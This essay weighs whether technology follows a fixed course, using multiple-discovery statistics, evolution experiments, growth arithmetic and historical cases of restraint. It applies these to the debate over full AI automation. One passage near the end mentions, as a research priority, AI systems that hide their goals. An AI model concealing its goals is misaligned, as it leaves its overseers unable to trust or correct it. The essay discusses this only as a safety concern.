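Barnett and colleagues' argument has a long history. In 1922, "Are Inventions Inevitable?" by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of multiple discovery. According to Heleo, they added that further research could lengthen the list considerably. By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases. He noticed that scholars had kept rediscovering multiple discovery itself since the early nineteenth century, and concluded that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley writes that two or more teams working independently invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same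 time. He adds that the exceptions often came from accidents or experimental errors.

The economist Matt Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of multiple discoveries show that independent discovery happens, but not how likely it is. He therefore looks for studies that also count the discoveries people made only once. In one of them, a survey of 1,947 scientists in 1966, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Other methods give similar or lower figures.

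In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the writer Brian Potter got a very different answer. He checked whether more than one person had worked on each of about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, which he took from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions.

| Sample | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| US patents, about 1996 to 2012 | about 0.02% |
| Scientists' research projects, 1966 | about 2.5% |
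| Protein structures, 1999 to 2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007 to 2011 | at most 5.6% |
| Historic inventions, counting only successes and near-successes | 38% |
| Historic inventions, also counting failed efforts and workable descriptions | 55% |

Most of the difference probably comes from how important the problem is. Many people look for a way to stop steel rusting, and seven men in four countries found one without knowing of each other, but few people work on the problem a typical patent solves. In the study of protein structures, the researchers could estimate how much attention a protein would attract before anyone had worked out its structure. Their results support this explanation, because promising proteins drew far more teams. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

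Clancy uses these rates to estimate how likely an idea is to stay unpublished if its discoverer gives up. If there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that someone else will publish it, the chance that nobody does in 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54 to 67 per cent. If the idea looks important and the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that it stays unpublished for 20 years is only 12 per cent. He concludes that the core of human knowledge would be fairly similar even if individual discoverers gave up, but its finer details could differ.

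The answer also depends heavily on how long we wait. If the yearly chance stayed at 2 to 3 per cent for a century, the chance that nobody would find the idea would fall to between 5 and 13 per cent. The claim that people would have found it anyway may therefore be true over a century but not over a decade. An idea with a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent would usually remain undiscovered even after a century.

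Wars have provided a rough test of how knowledge grows when scientists can't read each other's work. After the First World War broke out, scientists cited papers from the enemy's side 85 per cent less often, relative to how many such papers there were. To judge by the titles of their papers, the two sides' topics also drifted further apart each year until the war ended. If science followed a fixed course, they might have kept finding the same things separately. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. When it ended, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. But it is unclear whether the new ideas had much effect on the overall quality of American mathematics. A small effect is what we would expect if the two sides had the same core knowledge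 and differed only in the specialised topics they developed from it.

### What counts as the same invention

In 1948, Bell Labs tried to patent the transistor and discovered that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in 1926. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and he almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of his time. Whether the transistor is a multiple invention depends on whether a description is enough. Potter counts descriptions of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, but classifies them separately from serious attempts and from successes. Even the telephone is a borderline case, because he could classify Gray's work as an attempt or just a description.

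It is also hard to show that inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for vulcanising rubber. But Hancock apparently began after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made, so he might never have started without Goodyear.

As with the causes of the First World War, a vaguer description makes the result look more inevitable. Carl Gustaf Patrik de Laval built a steam turbine in 1882 and Charles Parsons built one in 1884, so "the steam turbine" has two inventors. But their turbines were of different types, and if we describe the invention narrowly enough to separate them, each type has one inventor. Similarly, researchers often cite two scientific papers together as the same discovery, but according to INSEAD Knowledge, some of these pairs are more alike than others.

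A more serious problem is that every list contains only things people did invent. Potter's sample consists of inventions that turned out to matter, so an equally important idea that nobody has had yet can't appear in it as a failure. Such ideas are easiest to miss when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Potter thinks this risk may be small, because inventors also often duplicated each other on a list that includes discoveries whose value people recognised only later, such as electrical induction. He calls this weak evidence, and it doesn't cover discoveries that nobody made.

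Even a perfect list would support only a limited kind of inevitability. If Hall had died as a child, the world would still have had Héroult's process, and vice versa, so cheap aluminium didn't depend on either man alone. But both lived in industrial countries that generated electricity and had a use for a light metal. Their example doesn't show what would have happened if those countries had agreed not to develop the process. Two inventors who read the same journals and want to sell to the same customers are also less independent than they look, like the 23 language models that had learned from much the same writing.

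### Separate societies and the missing carts

This is why Barnett and colleagues need evidence from separate societies, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had not exchanged ideas. The comparison is still less impressive than it looks, because the Spanish had invented few of the things on the list. They had learned to use zero from the Arab world, which had learned it from India. So the comparison is between two large regions within which societies had exchanged ideas for thousands of years. Like Wright's comparison of the same regions, it is good evidence only about the early stages of technology. By 1519, the Spanish had ocean-going ships and firearms and the Aztecs had neither. A determinist can say that the Aztecs were at an earlier stage of the same course, but nobody knows what they would have gone on to invent, because the Spanish conquered them.

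Barnett and colleagues also mention the wheel as something separate civilisations developed. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica knew about wheels and put them on children's toys, but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built a raised, paved road more than sixty miles long and had no carts to run on it. Historians often attribute this to the lack of large domesticated animals. Drago isn't convinced, because people can push a wheelbarrow, and the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

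He may be too quick to dismiss the usual explanation. A wheelbarrow may be worse than a basket on someone's back on a steep path, in which case the Aztecs were using the most efficient method available to them. But if a society that uses wheels confirms the theory and one that doesn't had good local reasons not to, no society could count against it. Drago makes the same complaint about restricting the theory to decisive technologies. A determinist can say of any unused technology that its advantages weren't decisive, or that not enough time has passed. To make a testable prediction, Barnett and colleagues would have to say in advance which technologies are decisive and how long people could hold out against them. They nearly do this for full automation, but they give no date.

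The same invention can also have different effects in different places. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but their script has thousands of characters, which made the type expensive to produce. European printers could do much more with it because their alphabet was small. This poses a problem for technological determinism's claim that technology shapes society, since each society's writing system affected what printers could do with the technology.

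### Running evolution again

Barnett and colleagues support their argument by pointing out that octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved similar eyes, each with a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago answers that humans have two eyes while spiders have eight, and that birds can fly while humans can't. Both sides could keep adding examples without settling the question. A better test would be to start evolution several times from the same point and compare the results.

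The biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment of this kind in 1988. He set up twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor, and his laboratory moved a small part of each one to fresh liquid every day. The bacteria lived on glucose. The liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present, so any population that evolved the ability to use it would gain a second food source. The researchers regularly froze samples, which they could later revive.

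All twelve populations became better at growing in these conditions, which supports the determinist's view. But for more than 30,000 generations none could use the citrate, although billions of mutations had occurred in each population. By generation 31,500, one population could use it, and its numbers rose sharply.

In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested two explanations for why the change had taken so long and happened only once. It might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria that already had certain others. They revived frozen bacteria from different points in the successful population's history and let them evolve again. If the first explanation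 was right, the starting point shouldn't have mattered.

The population's history did matter. Blount and colleagues found no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples were significantly more likely to evolve the ability to eat citrate. The researchers concluded that by generation 20,000 this population had acquired some mutation that made the later step possible. That earlier mutation can't have spread by letting bacteria eat citrate, because its bearers still couldn't.

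So the general improvement happened in all twelve flasks, but one major innovation depended on a particular history, even though the flasks were nearly identical. Unlike bacteria in separate flasks, people constantly copy each other's inventions, which supports both sides of the argument. Copying makes societies more alike, so it matters less in the long run which of them finds something first. It also lets one lucky discovery change the whole world.

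### Why historians see choices and economists see trends

Allan Dafoe, who works on the safety and governance of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss their opponents and that it covers several different ideas.

Some writers of the 1960s to 1980s treated technology almost as if it had a will of its own. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", in which people are only cogs. Jacques Ellul thought that people do make choices, but are under pressure to choose whatever works best. Dafoe uses "technological politics" for the more modest idea that people build their political aims into physical things. The long straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. He uses "technological momentum" for the way large systems become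 hard to change once people have invested in them, as when a city has sprawled so far that its residents need cars. Langdon Winner, who also wrote about technology's autonomy, stressed its unintended consequences, which change society in ways that are neither planned nor inevitable.

These ideas have very different implications for choice. If Parisian boulevards kept order for the government that built them, that government had a great deal of influence. Momentum makes later choices harder but early ones more important, which is nearly the opposite of what Barnett and colleagues believe. Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate this effect, though. He thinks that costs and benefits usually determine which technology wins, whatever people invested in early on. On his view, a little more investment in electric cars a century ago probably wouldn't have made them the normal kind.

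He also thinks some discoveries have a natural window. Researchers knew how to train neural networks long before they could do much with them, because computing was too expensive. If nobody had thought of the method by the time computing became cheap, any doctoral student could have found it by experimenting. On this view, the discovery couldn't have mattered much earlier and was unlikely to come much later. Barnett and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-4, which appeared about two years after enough computing power to train it became available. Drago replies that people built the modern AI industry through choices that didn't maximise profit, such as Google's decision to publish the design behind today's language models and the donations that started OpenAI. He thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer. That figure is hard to check, but even a much smaller one would mean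 the window is years wide.

When Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, he wanted to explain patterns such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. People in the department told him that nobody serious was a technological determinist. Many scholars there were social constructivists, who study in detail how people come to make a technology one way rather than another. In the early history of the bicycle, they found competing designs and inventors who didn't know what form the bicycle would eventually take. Dafoe noticed that scholars who work close up, with interviews and archives, tend to conclude that people's ideas and decisions matter, while those who compare centuries tend to find structure.

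He thinks both can be right, and compares them to scientists who study water. One group finds that wind makes ripples, and another that rocks make splashes. Then somebody who has travelled the world reports that the sea rises and falls with the position of the Moon. The others would be wrong to dismiss this because nobody has yet explained how the Moon could do it. Similarly, a historian's evidence that a dozen people argued over the shape of the bicycle doesn't refute the claim that transport gets faster over the centuries.

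The comparison is less helpful for thinking about control. Nobody can stop the tide by changing the ripples, because the tide doesn't depend on them. But a long-run trend in technology consists of what people do, and if enough of them did something else, there would be no trend. Dafoe therefore needs to explain why they don't.

### Competition as the thing that pushes

One slogan against determinism is that technology only opens a door, and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If most groups ignore a new technology but one uses it to become richer or stronger, the others will eventually have to adopt it too, or lose their resources to that group.

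He describes this as layers of selection. You can decide what to build in your own workshop, but to spread it you need money and tolerance from other people, so you face economic competition. A society that does well economically may still face a stronger neighbour. In his thesis he put the environment above both, since a society can defeat all its rivals and then ruin the land it lives on. So selection doesn't always favour the group that adopts the most technology, and restraint can be an advantage if the technology damages its users.

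Wars are rare, which helps explain why a historian reading letters may see no sign that competition shapes technology. People also anticipate competition. An aircraft designer uses a wind tunnel to avoid building a plane that crashes, and a government may modernise its army to avoid losing a war. Both respond to a failure that never happens. But this makes the theory harder to test. If a country adopts a technology without being under threat, Dafoe can say that it anticipated one, while a constructivist can say that it believed in military greatness. Dafoe admits this is a problem of method.

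A small calculation shows how strong the mechanism could be. Suppose two groups start out equal. One adopts every useful technology and grows by 3 per cent a year. The other refuses some of them and grows by 2 per cent. After *t* years, the faster group's share of the total is

1.03ᵗ / (1.03ᵗ + 1.02ᵗ)

| Years | Size of slower group | Size of faster group | Faster group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
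| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 19.2 | 73% |
| 200 | 52 | 369 | 88% |
| 500 | about 20,000 | about 2.6 million | 99% |

By year 500, the slower group is 20,000 times its original size and still refuses the technologies it dislikes. But the faster group has grown so much more that it owns almost the whole world, and a visitor might wrongly conclude that the faster group's way of life had been inevitable.

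To conclude that a faster-growing group threatens a slower one, we need to assume that it can turn its greater size into power over the slower group. It might conquer the slower group, or the two might compete for something that doesn't grow, such as land. If each spends the same fraction of its income on the same fixed stock of land, the slower group's share falls from half to less than a hundredth without any fighting. If the slower group can defend itself and already has everything it needs, the faster group's growth might not threaten it.

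### What gives people room to refuse

If the faster-growing group must be several times larger than the slower one to conquer it, strong defence can delay conquest for centuries. With growth rates of 3 and 2 per cent, the faster group takes about 113 years to become three times as large and 236 years to become ten times as large. With some weapons, no size advantage may be enough. A small country that can destroy an attacker's cities may deter a much bigger one for as long as its weapons work. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that fear of invasion hardly affects how it designs its cities. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but thought that claims about national security still strongly influence politics.

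Distance has a similar effect. Japan gave up firearms for roughly two centuries partly because the sea made it hard to invade. A group can also live under the protection of a larger one. In *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to the Mechanize essay, Keller gives the example of the Amish, who still exist despite the incentives of modern life. They don't have to fight off more efficient farmers, because the United States protects their property as it does everyone else's. Keller is a self-described technodeterminist who thinks it matters a great deal whether a society grows rice or wheat. But Keller also thinks there are exceptions, and compares them to water that hasn't reached the sea, such as mountain lakes and ice that has been frozen for over a million years.

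How long the advantage lasts matters as well as its size. If a technology makes its users 10 per cent richer once and both groups then grow at the same rate, the users' share rises from 50 to about 52 per cent and stays there. Refusing such a technology leaves a group somewhat poorer, much as taking longer holidays would, but its share doesn't keep shrinking. The result in the table depends on the gap in growth continuing for centuries.

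Groups can also agree to hold back. If two groups of equal size both grow at 2 per cent a year, each keeps half of the total indefinitely. The agreement may be hard to keep, since each side would gain by cheating, but a small growth advantage gives the other side time to notice. After ten years of secretly growing at 3 per cent, a cheater would still have only about 52 per cent of the total. Barnett and colleagues assume the world will stay too divided for agreements like this. They may be right, but humanity's ability to coordinate has changed over time, and a more united civilisation, or at the extreme a singleton, could choose whether to develop technologies that competing states can't safely forgo.

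These forms of protection get weaker as the advantage of automating grows. Suppose full automation raised a country's growth to 20 per cent a year while another country refused it and stayed at 2 per cent. If their economies started out the same size, the automated one would be ten times as large as the other after about 14 years and would produce 99 per cent of their combined output after 28. A country that cheated on an agreement not to automate would produce more than 80 per cent after ten years. The 20 per cent figure is invented, but Barnett and colleagues expect very rapid growth, and the calculation shows why their case is stronger for AI than it would be for the steam turbine. If they are wrong about the growth, most of the pressure to automate disappears.

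### Would competition lead to full automation?

They could be right about the growth but wrong about the kind of AI that produces it. Many people hope to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues compare giving a cleaner a better vacuum or a robotic arm with building a robot that cleans rooms by itself. Every room still needs a person if we only improve the cleaner's tools, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

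Some arithmetic supports the view that technology follows a fixed course. Suppose a job takes an hour, and a machine learns to do all of it except six minutes that need a human. However fast the machine gets, one person can finish at most ten jobs an hour, so producing more than that requires more workers. If the machine learns to do those last six minutes, that limit disappears. In any industry where the extra output is worth having, firms will be under strong pressure to remove the human.

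Drago, whose own company builds AI for individual people, thinks that AI that helps workers might keep up with AI that replaces them. Subsidies kept the solar industry alive until mass production made panels cheap enough to compete with coal. He argues that AI that assists workers could improve in the same way, because people who want to stay employed far outnumber firms that want to replace them. He also expects a large role for powerful systems that do only one thing, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2025, when he wrote this, he also pointed out that assistants were already useful while autonomous agents performed poorly. That argument is now much weaker, because agents can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

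His comparison with solar power also has a weakness. A buyer of electricity doesn't care whether it came from the sun, so solar panels only had to become cheap. A worker with an AI assistant has to stay cheaper or better than the AI alone, and that gets harder as the AI improves. Drago accepts that the opportunity may pass, because once many people have lost their jobs, they will have less money to spend on tools that might have kept them in work. He therefore wants people to develop such tools now, which makes sense only if people can still change the order of inventions.

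Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that machines will end up doing virtually every job, the tech tree doesn't determine who will own the machines or what will happen to the people who used to do those jobs. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People might still live well on investments, welfare payments or charity, and another Mechanize article argues that most of them will be richer than what anyone considers rich today. But Barnett also wrote that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

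Keller compares this with the end of the British Empire. Keller thinks Britain was bound to lose its colonies eventually because it was too small to keep paying for them. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died. All three countries reached the same endpoint, but India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

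Barnett and colleagues end their Mechanize essay by inviting software engineers to help accelerate the inevitable. They say that people can choose whether to hasten automation, and they want it sooner because they expect it to bring medical cures that could greatly extend billions of people's lives. So Drago isn't quite fair to argue that they wouldn't need to recruit if they believed the outcome was certain. If they are right about the cures, a ten-year delay could lead to an enormous number of deaths. But if people can bring automation forward by ten years, they can probably also delay it by ten, and use the time to decide who will own the machines and how everyone else will live. Keller also wants life-saving technology to spread quickly, and thinks the risks of moving faster might be worth taking. But the essay gives the benefits only a couple of paragraphs and hardly mentions the risks,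 and Keller thinks Barnett and colleagues should have argued properly that the benefits justify the risks, instead of writing as if they had no choice.

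## Have people ever stopped or redirected a powerful technology?

Barnett and colleagues think people can give up a powerful technology only if it has a good substitute or is slow to bring benefits. Otherwise, people can at most delay or regulate it.

People can hold back a technology in three ways. They can delay it, so that it arrives later than it would have. They can redirect it, so that a different version arrives or the same technologies arrive in a different order. Or they can prevent it. Nobody can be certain of having prevented a technology, since someone may still build it. But a delay can outlast everyone who was alive when it began, and for them it is effectively prevention.

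### Firearms in Japan

In the late sixteenth century, Japanese warlords fought one another with large numbers of guns. The Tokugawa shoguns took control of the country soon after 1600 and ruled it for about 250 years. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe says that the shoguns "sort of uninvented" firearms. They brought the gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people had forgotten how.

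Historians dispute this version, which Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made popular. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), the historian David Howell describes how common guns remained in the countryside, where farmers used them to keep animals off their crops. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. Japan mostly gave up improving guns. After a generation or two of peace, few people needed a better one, and by 1850 most Japanese guns still worked much as they had in 1600.

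Either way, Japan had fallen far behind by 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. According to Dafoe, Perry showed what his cannon could do and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to come back for an answer in a year. When they asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn everything it could from the West.

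The restraint held because Japan was an island with one strong government and no nearby enemy that could exploit its weakness. It failed when a distant power became strong enough to cross the sea in force. This fits the prediction by Barnett and colleagues that people can only delay a decisive technology. But this delay lasted about eight generations, during which Japan had hardly any wars. The people alive when it ended had to accept terms they would otherwise have refused.

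### Nuclear and biological weapons

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the real test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful. Many countries built and kept them despite international efforts to limit their spread, and there is no sign that the countries that have them will give them up soon.

States have abandoned most of the nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered, according to the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who counts between 31 and 38 of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Sweden did years of research before giving up in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs, then took them apart around 1990.

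Some of these decisions fit the theory, because a country such as West Germany could rely on American weapons instead of its own. South Africa had no such ally, but its region was becoming less dangerous and its white rulers could see that they would soon lose power, so they had less use for the bombs. Restraint can also turn out to be dangerous. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia has since invaded it twice. Whether keeping them would have protected Ukraine is disputed, since Moscow controlled the launch codes.

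States also rejected particular kinds of nuclear weapon. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Here a substitute does explain the restraint, since a country with ordinary hydrogen bombs gains little from a bigger one.

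The same explanation works fairly well for biological weapons. The United States ended its programme to develop them in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned them. But the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it, then secretly ran an enormous programme for the next two decades. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists biological weapons among the technologies people have slowed down, but adds that perhaps they "just aren't useful". Germs are slow, hard to aim and may infect the side that releases them. A government that already had nuclear weapons could give them up without losing much.

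The Soviet programme is a problem for both sides of the argument. Anyone who cites the treaty as a success has to explain why one of its main signatories ignored it. But although Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons were worth having, their rivals did without them for decades and didn't suffer for it.

### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and people began to worry that someone would clone a human. Thirty years later, nobody has shown that they have done it. Many countries forbid it, but no worldwide ban is binding.

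Barnett and colleagues call cloning an apparently genuine counterexample, but they think it is too early to conclude much from it. A clone takes as long to grow up as anyone else. If a government had cloned its best physicists in 1997, the clones would now be 29, and the government would only now be learning whether they were good at physics. This is reasonable, and it also means we can't learn much from cloning about technologies that produce benefits within a year.

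Grace finds the case more impressive because she thinks cloning and genetically modifying humans would make countries more competitive, yet hardly any country has pursued them, even without an agreement to hold back. A scientist in China went to prison for editing the genes of embryos that became the first gene-edited children. Prevention was therefore incomplete, but his example didn't start a race.

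People may have refused cloning partly because most find it repugnant and very few want to be cloned. They lost almost nothing by refusing it, except for some who couldn't have children in any other way. We should expect cloning to be easier to refuse than a technology that millions of people already use.

### Encryption

In the early 1990s, the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Companies that sold software abroad usually had to provide a weaker version. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls but give officials a way to listen in. According to Barnett and colleagues, the effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread worldwide over the internet.

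That is roughly right, although the government didn't remove most of its export restrictions until 2000. The best-known developer it pursued, Phil Zimmermann, had written a free program for encrypting email. Investigators spent three years on his case, then dropped it without charging him. By then anyone with a modem could get his program. Programmers in other countries could also write their own, and businesses wanted to take payments online without thieves reading their customers' card numbers.

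So the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption by a few years at most, and they unintentionally left a security weakness behind. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak encryption designed for export in the 1990s, because nobody had removed it from the software.

Barnett and colleagues give encryption as an example of a useful technology that was impossible to hold back. But encryption was also extraordinarily easy to copy, and that may matter just as much as its usefulness. The machines that print the most advanced computer chips are extremely useful too, but one Dutch company, ASML, has an effective monopoly on them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that the United States has used this monopoly to restrict what China can buy. People in the industry have told him that ASML's lead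 is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks catching up could take well over a decade. AI depends both on technology that is easy to copy and on technology that is hard to copy, since someone could steal a trained model's file in an afternoon, but training a model takes huge numbers of advanced chips.

### Could any case count against the theory?

These five cases fit the claim that restraint requires a substitute or a slow advantage fairly well:

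| Technology | Was there a close substitute? | Was there a quick, large advantage? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better firearms in Japan | Old guns and swords, while there was peace | Only once foreigners could invade | About two centuries of delay |
| Nuclear weapons | An ally's weapons, for some countries | Yes | Nine states have them, and most other programmes ended |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, for some countries | Doubtful | A ban, and a large secret programme |
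| Human cloning | Ordinary reproduction, for most people | No | No confirmed case so far |
| Strong encryption | No | Yes | Controls failed within a decade |

But the middle two columns are much easier to fill in when you already know what is in the last one. We can see that nuclear weapons give their owners an advantage because somebody built them. If physicists in 1940 had all refused to work on the bomb, people might now say that it had never been practical.

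Maas thinks people have often stopped or redirected powerful technologies. People remember dangerous weapons that were built and treaties that failed, while plans for machines that nobody built get little attention. When a government rejects a technology because of its risks, later writers may assume that it would have raced ahead if it had thought the technology would work. Maas accepts that some governments did doubt the technology would work, but others were worried about their treaty obligations, their reputation or the danger itself.

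Maas's list of unused technologies is long, and some of the reasons are very ordinary. People in England did not use mechanised sawmills for centuries, partly because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Other entries are weaker. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to the feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries were probably a major cause.

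Grace adds that useful inventions can wait a long time even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. It's hard to think of a technology with a quicker or larger benefit, and there was no good substitute. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". Penicillin did arrive, so this is evidence only about delay. But if a technology this useful can wait 11 years without opposition, a deliberate effort might delay one for longer.

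A stronger candidate is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. This can show whether a vaccine works much sooner than waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts includes it in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a collection of cases in which someone seemed to have a large incentive to use a technology and didn't. Challenge trials for COVID-19 would have brought benefits quickly, and AI Impacts estimates that the reluctance to run them led to trillions of dollars in losses and between 100,000 and a million deaths.

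Barnett and colleagues have a good answer to this. Their claim is about technologies that give a decisive advantage to those who adopt them, and most of the people that a faster trial would have saved had no say in whether it went ahead. Ordinary trials were also a substitute, though a slower one. But each such condition means the claim covers fewer technologies. To refute it, we would need a technology that everyone in the world, including every government, refused for a very long time, although they knew that it would quickly make its owner rich or powerful and had no substitute.

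Barnett and colleagues also make the bolder prediction that any country that refuses AI will soon fall well behind the others. The equivalent claim about nuclear weapons would have been wrong. More than 180 countries don't have them, and many of those countries are rich and safe. They benefit from alliances, treaties and the reluctance of nuclear states to use their weapons. So even when some country is sure to build a technology, the others don't necessarily have to.

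Maas and Grace both ask what this means for AI. Grace points out that a machine that would probably destroy its makers offers them no advantage, so there would be no economic pressure to overcome. People would only have to recognise the danger, but they might fail to or disagree about it, and then the most optimistic developer would be the most likely to go ahead. Maas is cautious because he thinks restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work before it earned anything, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he thought these conditions were missing or weaker for AI, and the first two are certainly missing now.

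Restraint is not good in itself. Grace's own list includes the American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. If trials had led to a vaccine that prevented even one in ten of those deaths, a 25-year delay would have meant 1.25 million more deaths.

### Changing the order

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that people can't prevent a decisive technology, people might still be able to change what arrives before it. Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper that Nielsen quotes at length.

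Bostrom started from a premise close to theirs. He argued that a technology that is possible and very profitable probably can't be stopped, because a ban would have to cover many independent countries. An imperfect ban is good enough for some things, such as the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But if someone could build tiny robots that copied themselves in the wild, a single breach might be fatal. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". For biology, this would mean working hard on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

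This could work even if his completion conjecture is true and every important capability arrives eventually. Suppose a weapon arrives in year 10 and a defence against it in year 20, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in each of the ten years between. The chance of a catastrophe before the defence arrives is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

| What people do | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
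|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 20 | 18% |
| Bring the defence forward by five years | Year 10 | Year 15 | 10% |
| Also delay the weapon by five years | Year 15 | Year 15 | 0% |
| Delay both by five years | Year 15 | Year 25 | 18% |
| Speed up both, but the weapon more | Year 3 | Year 18 | 26% |

By year 25, the world has the same two technologies in every row. But in some rows it is much less likely to have survived that long. Delaying everything equally makes no difference to the risk in this example, because what matters is the gap. (It would help if people used the extra time to work on the defence, but then they would not be delaying everything equally.)

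In the interview, Dafoe illustrates the idea with the seatbelt. Even before engines existed, people could have seen that passengers in a fast vehicle need something to hold them in place. In principle, they could have invented seatbelts before cars and fitted them from the start, instead of waiting decades while passengers went through windscreens.

### Why it is hard to choose the order

Dafoe thinks the idea is very important, but he has two doubts about whether people can put it into practice. First, they have to find two paths that would both work with a bit more effort. Few people can reliably tell which technology is about to become possible, and anyone who could would be able to start a very profitable business, so others are probably already pursuing any promising path. Second, they have to predict where each path leads, including what people will invent later because of it. Historians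 have trouble explaining the effects of existing technologies, so there is little reason to expect people to foresee the effects of future ones.

The seatbelt example makes both problems easy to miss, because we already know that cars succeeded and how they kill people. In 1850, an inventor worried about transport safety might just as reasonably have worked on making airships safer.

Dafoe also asks how much would have happened anyway. People who were worried about advanced AI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method also made chatbots much more useful, so companies had good reason to develop it themselves. Dafoe guesses that without the people who cared about safety, it might have arrived about two years later. He still thinks safety research is a good bet, but he would like people to concentrate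 on problems that companies won't solve in time by themselves, such as AI systems that hide their goals.

Nielsen questions whether we can tell which technologies are protective. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles could attack an enemy that has none without much fear of retaliation, so the enemy may decide to strike before the shield is ready. Vaccines come closer to being purely defensive, but an army that had vaccinated its own soldiers could release the disease. Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless someone designs it very carefully. Nielsen has discussed such examples with thoughtful people, and many of them called the answer obvious but disagreed about what it was.

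In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence itself as a technology worth promoting, partly because it would shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of self-copying robots and the development of defences against them. Nielsen replies that if superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders, it would make things worse, as in the last row of the table. He also suspects that such judgements follow fashion. Around 2002, many people worried about nanotechnology and few about superintelligence, and by 2024 it was the other way round.

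Nielsen also objects that Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power never got it banned everywhere, but they made some kinds of reactor so expensive to develop that nobody developed them. You could reply that those reactors can't have had much commercial potential. Nielsen answers that commercial potential depends partly on laws and on what the public will tolerate, so people can change it. If he is right, Bostrom's premise is less of a fixed limit than it appears.

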